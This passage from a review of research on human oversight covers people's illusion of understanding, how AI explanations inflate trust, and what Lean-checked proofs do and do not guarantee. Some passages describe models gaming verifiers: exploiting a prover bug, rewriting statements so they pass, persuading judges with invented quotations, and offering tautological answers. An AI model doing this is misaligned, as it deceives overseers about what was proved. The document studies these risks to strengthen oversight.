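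Researchers have studied approval training for prose and code, and the loss and recovery of legibility in short mathematical solutions, directly with people. They have tested the separate translator, the 2026 debate training and the selection of Lean proofs only with models as verifiers or judges. People benefited from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but those debaters were not trained against their judges. The invented quotations and spurious objections that persuaded model judges might work better or worse on people.

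If a proof assistant were the judge, a model would earn no reward for confident language or length. But a model rewarded for every accepted proof could still earn reward by changing what the statement means, as in the car example. None of these experiments measured how often people would notice such changes from a model trained this way.

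## Experiments on the feeling of understanding

An overseer who feels that they understand an argument has little reason to keep checking it, so how many errors they catch depends partly on how closely this feeling matches real understanding. In Wang and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people preferred whichever form worked less well for them, which is one reason to doubt that the match is close. Psychologists have directly measured the gap between felt and real understanding, though mostly for everyday devices such as zippers and can openers rather than for arguments.

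### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) devised the standard procedure, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes step by step:

1. People learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. For four of the items, they write an explanation in which each step causes the next.
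4. They answer a question about each of the four that requires knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. This drop is called the illusion of explanatory depth. It was large for devices and natural phenomena such as tides, much smaller for facts (national capitals) and stories (film plots), and absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. General overconfidence can't explain the drop, because it should have affected every kind of knowledge.

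Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the illusion for devices in three studies with 607 people. They tested whether power makes it worse, which matters because overseers have the final say. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarize four reasons Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate their understanding. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They mistake being able to name a system's parts for knowing how the parts work. They can't easily tell when an explanation is complete, as they can with a simple answer such as the name of a capital city. They also rarely practice explaining complex things, so they seldom discover that they can't.

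All four could affect someone reading an argument. In the car example, a reader can recognize "both legs", "equally" and "average speed" and follow every sentence while the text is on the screen. The reader would notice that the reason is missing only by trying to say why equal distances should give the two speeds equal weight.

Some of the drop may come from how researchers ask the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, people may first rate how well they know what a zipper is for, then have to explain how its parts interact.

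Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this with 83 students. Some rated their general understanding of a zipper and an air pump, as in the original procedure, while others rated how deeply they understood the physical workings. The narrower question reduced the drop by about 0.6 standard deviations and eliminated it for the air pump. People may therefore know more about the limits of their understanding than the original results suggest, if the question is specific.

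This is a reason not to ask an overseer "Do you understand the argument?", since someone who knows what the argument is meant to show could honestly say yes. "Do you know why step 4 follows from step 3?" is harder to misread. Numbered steps make such questions easier to ask because each inference has a label.

### Would code feel different from prose?

None of these experiments compared code with prose. But a program is a procedure, while explanatory prose usually gives causes or reasons. If procedures produce little or no illusion of understanding, people may judge their understanding of a program more accurately than their understanding of a prose explanation.

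There are good reasons not to rely on this inference. Most people have cooked pasta and know when they have described all the steps, but an overseer may never have seen a program like the one they are reviewing. The beginners in Zi and colleagues' experiment often seem to have recognized what a function was for and stopped there.

Following a procedure is also different from knowing why it gives the right result. Someone can trace `(60 + 30) / 2` without a mistake and still believe that it calculates the car's average speed. Naming the function `averageSpeed` makes this worse, because readers may take the name as evidence of what the code calculates. The contrast therefore suggests, at most, that experienced programmers will know whether they can say what a program does, not whether they understand why it is correct.

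### Explanations from AI systems

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to an AI system that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table, with colors showing how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants had to learn how the system behaved in general.

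A moderator supervised 40 people by video call, and another 107 took part online without supervision. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points:

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the system's output in eight cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
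| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel they understood the system better, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than before they saw any explanations. On the test, the supervised group got an average of 2.85 of the eight predictions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

People understood the system somewhat, but much less than they thought. The experiment can't show whether the explanations taught them anything, because nobody took the test before seeing the explanations. It also tested how well people understood the system, not whether they could tell if a particular prediction was right.

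Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people notice a specific defect in AI systems. They had the systems answer questions about pictures and showed them some of the pictures in black and white. They chose questions that the systems answered correctly when the picture was in color and wrongly when it was in black and white. The 160 participants saw every picture in color and didn't know about the change. Half saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw their explanations.

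In one case, a system given a black-and-white picture said that the season was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The system had guessed the color of the trees, and its explanation concealed this defect when it could have revealed it.

The participants' average ratings for the wrong answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| What people rated | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
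|---|---|---|
| Ability to recognize colors | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Ability to recognize shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Ability to recognize materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding of the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Explanations raised every rating significantly. Some of the increase could be reasonable, since an explanation that correctly mentions a cylinder is evidence that the system can recognize shapes. But such evidence can't justify the higher rating for colors, which the system could not detect.

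The ratings stayed low even with explanations because people could see from the picture that the answer was wrong. An overseer who can't check the answer independently has less protection. The experiment doesn't show how much worse they would do, but the earlier experiments on persuasive explanations suggest they would often accept the answer.

### The effect of asking a chatbot

The way people receive an explanation can also affect how well they think they understand it. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students explained the answers to four questions. One group first asked a customized version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. Another group received the same answers directly, and a control group received nothing. The students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote an explanation and then rated it.

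The gap between prediction and later rating was largest in the chatbot group. That group's explanations were also less accurate than those of students who received the same texts directly. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025), a conference presentation, appears to report the same experiment, so the two accounts should probably count as one piece of evidence.

This comparison is useful for oversight because it changed only how the students got the content. An overseer who questions a model may feel that the conversation has deepened their understanding when it has not. But the students may have read the text less carefully in a chat window, and they did not have to find errors in it. They also had no need to ask the follow-up questions that make a real conversation useful.

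*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests two reasons why AI could strengthen the illusion. People may feel that they already know what they can easily look up, and they may mistake a shallow explanation from an authoritative source for a deep one. Careless use could also strengthen the illusion. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, most participants copied questions into a chatbot and accepted its output without much checking. Their confidence was high whether their answers were right or wrong.

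### Technical detail that impresses readers

Fluent prose may give readers a false feeling of understanding. Formal notation is harder to read, but that might not make it safer, because people may also give an argument credit for being difficult. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this with 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research.

Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson randomly chose one abstract and added a sentence introducing a mathematical model of "sequential effects," with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Nothing in either abstract corresponded to the equation's symbols. Participants then rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

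| Field of degree | People | Extra points for the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The increase was statistically significant overall, for the humanities and social sciences, and for the "other" group. It was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100, so experience reading research did not seem to protect against it.

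The people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology were not impressed by the nonsense equation, but they didn't noticeably penalize it either, since their average of −1.3 could easily be chance. If the equation counts as a planted error, even the best-qualified group barely reacted to it in their ratings.

Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training find it hard to evaluate an equation critically, but acknowledges that the experiment didn't test this explanation. The groups may have differed in other ways. The added sentence also said that the researchers had developed a model, so a reader who took this on trust could reasonably conclude that they had done more work. Showing another group the same sentence without the equation would have separated the effect of the notation from that of the claim.

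Eriksson also describes an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the extra information, but neuroscience experts found them no more satisfying, or even less so. Together, the two experiments suggest that technical detail is most likely to impress people who can't judge whether it is relevant.

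Overseers will often be in that position. Neither experiment used formal proofs or measured catch rates, and Fan and colleagues found no consistent effect of equations on misplaced trust in AI answers. But one of the students who used LeanSide trusted it more just because the Lean code existed. Such trust makes sense if Lean has checked the right statement. An overseer who sees only formal notation can't tell whether any program has checked it, or what a successful check would show.

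### Explaining or predicting before judging

If trying to explain something exposes gaps in understanding, overseers could write an explanation of an argument before deciding whether to accept it. Chromik and colleagues' results suggest that this works only when people make an effort. The supervised group spent nearly 11 minutes writing an explanation, and their ratings of their own understanding fell significantly. The online group spent less than seven minutes, and their ratings barely changed. The two groups also came from different populations, so supervision and time may not explain the whole difference.

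Lower confidence in one's understanding may not lead to a different decision. Elsayed and Verheyen asked 80 students to explain how ChatGPT produces and verifies its answers (*ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, 2024). The students then rated their understanding lower but were no less willing to submit its text as part of an assignment. Their willingness may have depended more on convenience or on what they thought was morally acceptable. Accepting an argument should depend more directly on understanding it, but the result shows that researchers need to measure the decision directly.

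Explaining something can also lower people's confidence in their knowledge of other things. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers et al. (2023) found that explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things too. Some of the drop therefore reflects a general loss of confidence. The usual account, which *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* mentions, does not explain all of the drop, because it says only that trying to explain something draws attention to gaps in what the person knows about it.

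An overseer who just became less confident about everything would reject more sound arguments as well as more flawed ones. Having overseers explain arguments would therefore improve oversight only if it helped them find the step that fails. The self-explanation training improved students' comprehension of proofs, which gives some reason to hope that it would. Less encouragingly, drawing example paths before giving a verdict did not significantly improve people's accuracy on Hurley and colleagues' robot specifications. A better test would use both sound and flawed arguments, and have some overseers explain each one while others reread it for the same length of time.

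Predictions need feedback to be useful. In Chromik and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of their own understanding fell significantly only after they saw the results of their predictions. Until then, they could give wrong answers and still feel that they understood the system.

Code and formal definitions have an advantage here because a computer can supply the feedback. In the car example, an overseer could consider a return trip at 1 km/h. The 120 km back would alone take 120 hours, so the average speed for the whole 240 km must be below 2 km/h. The correct definition gives about 1.97 km/h, while the midpoint gives 30.5 km/h. If the overseer predicts this limit and then has Lean calculate the value, the bad definition is hard to miss, even though Lean accepted the theorem that used it.

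A chatbot defending its argument in prose could also work out the new case, but the overseer would have to check that calculation too. The test also requires a case where the two definitions give clearly different answers. For a return trip at 59 km/h, the answers differ by less than 0.01 km/h, so both would seem to confirm the overseer's prediction.

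## The record of computer-checked proofs and formal statements

Formalizing serious mathematics used to be slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, an AI system at Anthropic wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Overseers can now realistically ask for checked proofs of hard results, and the proofs released so far provide a first record of which errors formal checking catches and which it misses.

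### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is based on type theory, in which every object has a type, such as "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the object and compares it with the statement. Here is a very small example:

```lean
theorem alarm_sounds (Smoke Alarm : Prop)
    (rule : Smoke → Alarm) (seen : Smoke) : Alarm :=
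  rule seen
```

The theorem assumes a proof that smoke sets off the alarm (`rule`) and a proof that there is smoke (`seen`). Its conclusion is `Alarm`, and the last line is the proof. The kernel treats `rule` as a function that turns any proof of `Smoke` into a proof of `Alarm`. It checks that `seen` is a proof of `Smoke`, which makes `rule seen` a proof of `Alarm`, and accepts the theorem. If `seen` were a proof of `Alarm` and the theorem's conclusion were `Smoke`, the kernel would reject the last line, because `rule` does not turn a proof of `Alarm` into a proof of `Smoke`. Some of the trained readers of Z mistakenly reversed a rule in this way in the reactor example.

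A long proof is the same kind of object with far more parts. People and AI systems usually build it with tactics, which are small programs that search for a proof, such as `norm_num` in the car example. A tactic can contain mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, adds in *Lean* that users can export proofs and check them independently, so they don't have to rely on one program.

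This matters because the software can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, links to an August 2026 report on a soundness bug in the kernel (one that could let a false proof through). Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe an earlier bug outside the kernel that let a search tactic report success for a theorem the kernel had not checked in the normal way. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. The paper warns that models trained with rewards for accepted proofs will exploit any such loophole, so overseers need a version of Lean with known bugs fixed.

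### What a person still has to read

When the kernel accepts a proof, it has established that the statement follows from certain definitions and axioms. A person still has to read all of these.

The axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, are the quickest to check. If a file contains the line `axiom h : P`, anyone can prove P by citing h. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. A proof that uses `native_decide`, which settles a claim by running compiled code, also adds an axiom. The overseer must then trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that bugs in this part of the software have made it possible to prove false statements. The comparator tool checks for these problems automatically.

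Definitions take more care, because familiar symbols can have unfamiliar meanings. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another has to give a natural number. Lean therefore sets 0 − 1 to 0, which makes this harmless-looking claim false:

```lean
theorem down_and_up (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n
```

For n = 5, the left side is 4 + 1 = 5. For n = 0, it is 0 + 1 = 1. Lean will never accept a proof of this theorem, so the likely harm is a false alarm, in which an overseer blames a sound argument for a bad translation. But the same convention can also make an empty claim look important:

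```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance payment : ℕ) :
    balance - payment ≥ 0
```

In Lean, one can prove that a balance minus a payment is at least 0 for every natural-number balance and payment, because no natural number is below 0. The proof doesn't guarantee that a payment program never overdraws an account, although the statement looks as if it does. With a balance of 2 and a payment of 3, Lean's subtraction gives 0, so the statement still holds. Lean has similar conventions elsewhere, such as setting 2/0 and the real square root of −1 to 0.

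How much a person has to read varies enormously:

| Claim | Formal statement and definitions to check |
|---|---|
| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Nine lines, using Mathlib's definition of the function |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib |

An OpenAI model produced the zeta result, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, in a 199-page paper. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) see little room for rigging in such a short statement. The Hodge conjecture takes much more to state because Mathlib does not yet define the objects it concerns. According to Xena, a Lean expert can usually check a statement easily, but not one that depends on thousands of lines of unreviewed definitions.

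### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's earlier mathematical releases in 2026 were small and fully checked in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that all ten solutions had Lean certificates. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI also fully formalized its September results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in Lean.

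The next release, on October 6, was much larger. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results had a complete formal proof.

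The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena confirms that none of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had warned in a note, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

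A faithful formal version of the argument would have failed at the step with the wrong sign. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that papers with Lean code contained fewer errors. About 55% of the papers had no code, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about 17% of the time. And since all three withdrawals came from one error, counting them as a single event is fairer, and that event had about a 55% chance of involving papers without code anyway.

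There was also no control group. OpenAI published formal versions as it obtained them, so the papers with code may have been the easier ones to formalize. To measure the effect of checking, someone would have to choose papers at random for formalization and have experts look equally hard for errors in the rest. The public record also leaves out any mistakes that Lean exposed before the release, when it may have been most useful.

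Retraction Watch also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

Some papers also came with Lean code that did not prove their main claim. By Xena's count, 290 theorems had code, and in around 38 cases (13%) the code did not even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the conjecture's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but an overseer who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

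Producing proofs had become much faster than reading the formal statements. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that these statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena said that such tests had still not been done systematically, though it gave no reason to expect failures.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that it follows a 1995 account of the original proof by Wiles and Taylor, rather than the modern argument that Buzzard had been formalizing. Katz's questions had exposed a serious flaw in the original proof before publication, and Lean has now checked the repaired version in full.

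Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He ran it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, in case it was harmful, and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims until he saw the code compile, meaning that Lean had processed all of it without errors. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it. An outsider did therefore check the code, but ideally an overseer would use a machine that the developer does not control.

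Fermat's Last Theorem is short, but it is still possible to state it wrongly. Xena gives an example much like this one:

```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, xⁿ + yⁿ is different from zⁿ for all natural numbers x, y, z and n with n greater than 2. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. The definition still compiles, because a statement doesn't have to be true for Lean to process it. A model asked to prove the statement would fail, but it could prove the opposite and present that as a fully checked "disproof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

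The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that each one either belongs to one of three kinds of infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof over several decades.

In 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which AI agents had written from an initial blueprint. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that it is 43.1 million lines long. They found a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a result used in the classification, and took a different route to avoid it.

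The finding fits Lamport's evidence that errors in published proofs are common, but it doesn't measure how often human readers catch them, because the aim was to complete a proof, not to audit every paper. If a published step was wrong but its conclusion was true, an agent could prove the conclusion another way without anyone recording the error.

The formal statement also might not match what mathematicians mean by the classification. The definitions are in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove.

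That reasoning works only for definitions that are too narrow. If the definition of one family were so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless. A proof of 43 million lines makes such a simple mistake unlikely, but a person can rule it out only by reading the definitions.

### Audits of formal statements

Researchers have looked for mistakes in formal statements mainly in benchmarks, the collections of problems they use to test AI systems. Many of the statements had been in use for years, often by people who assumed that machine-checked results must be reliable.

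Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. For each one, an AI system has to write a program and prove in Lean that the program meets a specification a person wrote in advance. The audit flagged 80 of the 161 specifications as arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

The specifications tended to demand too little. A similar mistake would be to require only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean could correctly certify it. This is a problem for any scheme in which the overseer writes the trusted specification, because people who knew Lean wrote CLEVER and still seem to have made a mistake in half of the cases.

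Another 13 problems had descriptions with more than one defensible reading, like the earlier request for the elements that two lists share.

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) reviewed 488 competition problems widely used to measure progress in automated proof. They found 16 formal statements that were unprovable, for reasons such as missing brackets, and corrected over 300 statements in all. Many of these had been easier than the original problem, for instance because they covered only nonnegative numbers when the problem asked about all real numbers.

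Researchers had reported that models translated about 97% of the problems correctly and proved about 69% of the formal versions. If both figures were accurate and independent, models should have solved about 67% of the problems starting from ordinary language. When people compared each result with the original problem, they found that the best combination of translator and prover had solved only about 36%.

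Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements from five benchmarks and their later versions. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and Lean certified 398 of them as defects, for example by proving that a statement had a counterexample. The others are warnings about risky patterns, such as division without a guarantee that the divisor is nonzero, and some are false alarms. The totals also count the same problem several times if it appears in several versions, so they don't give an error rate.

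These are typical errors, with their likely effects:

| Error | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the claim is missing | A problem asks when two quantities are equal, but the formal version covers only an inequality between them | Lean accepts a proof of half the claim |
| The assumptions contradict each other | A sequence may have no period smaller than N, but 0 always counts as a period | Lean accepts any conclusion |
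| A condition is missing | A variable has lost its definition | A true claim becomes impossible to prove |
| Lean's conventions differ from ordinary ones | Subtraction stops at 0 | Either |
| A variable has the wrong range | "Positive integer" becomes "natural number", which includes 0 | Either |
| The original problem is wrong | Two variables are swapped | No proof exists |

Errors that make a claim impossible to prove waste effort and can lead an overseer to reject a sound argument, but people usually notice them. Errors that make a claim easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof then passes Lean's check.

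### One statement in full

One of the problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined is about integers x and y that satisfy x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u standing for y − 2x, it gives the general solution as

$$x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n.$$

The Lean version, slightly shortened, is:

```lean
theorem general_solution (x y u : ℤ) (n : ℕ) :
    x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4*x*y → x + u * √3 = (2 + √3)^n
```

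One easy case, x = 0 and y = 1, is enough to show the mistakes. Both sides of the first equation are 0, so this is a solution, and u is 1. The formula then requires √3, about 1.73, to be a power of 2 + √3, but the powers are 1, 3.73 and so on, so the original problem is wrong. Replacing y with u + 2x turns the first equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the formula has x and u swapped. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, which gives 1 = 1 for this case when n = 0.

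The translation into Lean added more errors. It omits the condition that u = y − 2x, and it states the formula for every n, though the problem requires it only for some n. With x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, the theorem implies that 0 = 1.

The corrected formula that Ammanamanchi and colleagues give is still incomplete. For x = 0 and y = −1, the first equation holds and u is −1, but no power of a positive number is negative. They also say a theorem of linear algebra requires a finite-dimensional space, although it is true in infinite-dimensional ones too. These are small slips in a careful audit, but they show that experts can misjudge a statement even when they are looking for mistakes.

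### Test cases, counterexamples and second translations

An overseer can try an easy case by hand, as with the car's return trip at 1 km/h. In property-based testing, a program does this on a large scale by generating many inputs and checking whether a specification treats them as it should. Sosso and colleagues report that earlier researchers had flagged 18 of CLEVER's 161 problems this way. A random search that tested specifications and programs together had found counterexamples for 10.

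If the 80 specifications flagged in the later audit were the only faulty ones, the earlier tests caught at most 23% of them and the random search at most 13%. The audit's findings went to the benchmark's creators for review, but any mistakes that none of the AI agents noticed remain uncounted, so the true rates could be lower.

The audit itself used a different method, in which AI agents read each problem in ordinary language, wrote their own specification, and tried to prove it equivalent to the existing one. If they could not, they had to explain why. An overseer could use this method to compare translations by two models. Disagreement is a reason to look more closely, though both translations may be reasonable. On the 80 problems whose existing specifications the audit considered sound, Claude wrote a valid specification for 77 in its first two runs, but could prove only 61 equivalent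 to the existing ones.

Agreement between specifications also doesn't prove that they are faithful, because two models can make the same mistake, and any two specifications that no program can satisfy are logically equivalent.

### Proving two incompatible answers

If a question has only one right answer, a faithful formal version should not allow proofs of two. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, use this as a test. In their example, some children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. A faulty translation forgets that each child gets 4 and requires only that the answer divide 12. In simplified form, it is:

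```lean
theorem children : ∃ each : ℕ, 12 = 3 * each
```

This means that 12 is 3 times some number `each`, which is true because 12 = 3 × 4. But replacing 3 with 6 also gives a true statement, because 12 = 6 × 2. Lean accepts both, so the translation must be wrong. The faithful version is 3 × 4 = 12, and replacing 3 with 6 makes it false.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 626 problems with unique answers. It flagged 1.8% of translations by GPT-5.6 Sol and at least 6.1% of those by openly available models. A flag is very strong evidence of an error, but the method misses translations that allow only a single, wrong answer. Nobody counted all the unfaithful translations, so these figures do not show what share of them the method catches.

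They also describe a trick that this test would miss. A model asked to find all real x with x² = 4 can answer "the set of all x with x² = 4". Lean accepts a proof that this answer is correct, although the model has not solved the equation. Lin and colleagues prevent this by letting their model propose only plain numbers as new answers.

### Translating the statement back into prose

The students who used LeanSide caught most unfaithful translations by reading a version translated back into prose, though the researchers had asked them to judge each one. Developers often automate the comparison with the original by having another model make it. Ospanov and colleagues compared such an automated judge with people on miniF2F, using two translation models, Herald and Kimina:

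| Translator | Attempts per problem | Correct according to the automated judge | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | Up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | Up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the judge was too strict and must have rejected at least a third of the Kimina translations that people considered correct. With up to 128 attempts, it approved a Herald translation for at least 35% of problems where people did not find a correct one. This is probably because more attempts give the judge more chances to approve an unfaithful translation. Arcadia Alignment's researchers saw a similar effect when they selected the solutions that a weak judge rated highest.

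*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter check on statements from university textbooks. A translation passed only if two models from different companies both rated it at least 9 out of 10. In a random sample of 53 translations that compiled, three people judged six to be unfaithful. The check caught four of those six (67%) and wrongly rejected three of the 47 faithful ones (6%). Six unfaithful translations are far too few for a reliable estimate of the catch rate.

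Zhang and colleagues also found that Lean code can compile without faithfully translating the original statement. Their system produced code that compiled for 87.2% of 227 statements, but only 57.7% also passed the two models' check for faithfulness. People confirmed that 54 of the 67 translations that compiled but failed this check were wrong. Lean's error messages helped the system write code that compiled, but nearly half of the improvement came from translations that failed the check. LeanSide's translation model had similarly produced code that Lean accepted by silently correcting students' mistakes.

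Newer models translate much better. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, accepted 21% of its own translations but 83% of those by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review found errors in only four of the 54 translations by the newer models that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it partly judged its own work, but Lean also proved that some rejected translations were equivalent to accepted ones. As errors become rarer, an overseer who relies on an older model as judge will spend most of their time on false alarms.

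People don't always agree on whether a translation is faithful. Each pair of the three reviewers gave the same verdict on between 76% and 91% of the translations. In one case, two reviewers rejected a translation and one accepted it. They disagreed about a property that wasn't written in the formal statement but followed automatically from the type of an object in it. Lean removes disagreements about whether a step needs more detail, but similar disagreements can arise when people judge the statement.

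### Checking a prose proof with Lean

An overseer who receives a proof in prose can also have a model translate individual steps into Lean. This creates an extra risk, because a powerful prover may reach the conclusion by a different route and miss the mistake in the original argument. Suppose a proof argues from A to B and then from B to C. A Lean proof that C follows from A establishes that conclusion, but either original step may still be wrong.

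*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a proof into small steps and checks the suspicious ones separately. The system counts a result from Lean only if a model judges that the formal statement matches the original step. On 350 competition problems, it identified the first faulty step, or recognized that there was none, in 81.4% of cases, compared with 72.3% for the same underlying model reading the proof directly. On 200 university problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. Some of the gain may have come from splitting the proofs, which could also help a reader who never uses Lean.

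## The dispute over what formal proof gives an overseer

Lean's kernel can check proofs that are too long for anyone to read, but people disagree about how much this helps an overseer. Miranda is optimistic and proposes that a machine check the answer while a person checks the question. Miranda was responding to a colleague's worry that models write faster than people can read, so people skim the text, trust it and move on. Another colleague had noticed students who were sure they had found something but couldn't explain why or catch errors in it.

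Miranda admits to the same temptation, but thinks the problem looks hopeless only if checking means one person reads everything. With a formal proof, the person needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May 2026, Miranda did not understand the construction well enough to comment on it. Miranda thought this made formalization more urgent, because expert review alone can't keep up with such arguments.

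### Long definitions and changing requirements

The proposal works only if the statement is much shorter than what the overseer would otherwise have to read. The statement is much shorter even for the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal proof has about 7,700 lines for every line of definitions.

Long definitions make it harder to be sure the statement is right. If each of the classification's 5,600 lines of definitions independently had one chance in a thousand of containing a mistake, the chance that all of them were right would be about 0.4%. A finished proof rules out only the mistakes that would make the theorem impossible to prove, and the audits of benchmarks found many mistakes that left the theorem provable.

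Formal proof helps an overseer less with ordinary software. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) points out that the specification of a real system is often about as large as the system itself, and can change daily or even hourly. Its extreme example is the payroll of the French National Railroad, which used more than 3,000 pay rates. A formal proof that the payroll program met its specification would be much longer than either. An overseer relying on the proof would still have to read the specification, which saves little reading if it is as long as the program they would otherwise have read or tested.

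An overseer can avoid this problem by asking for a proof of one property that can be stated briefly, such as that the program never pays anyone twice for the same month. But the proof then covers only a small part of what the program does.

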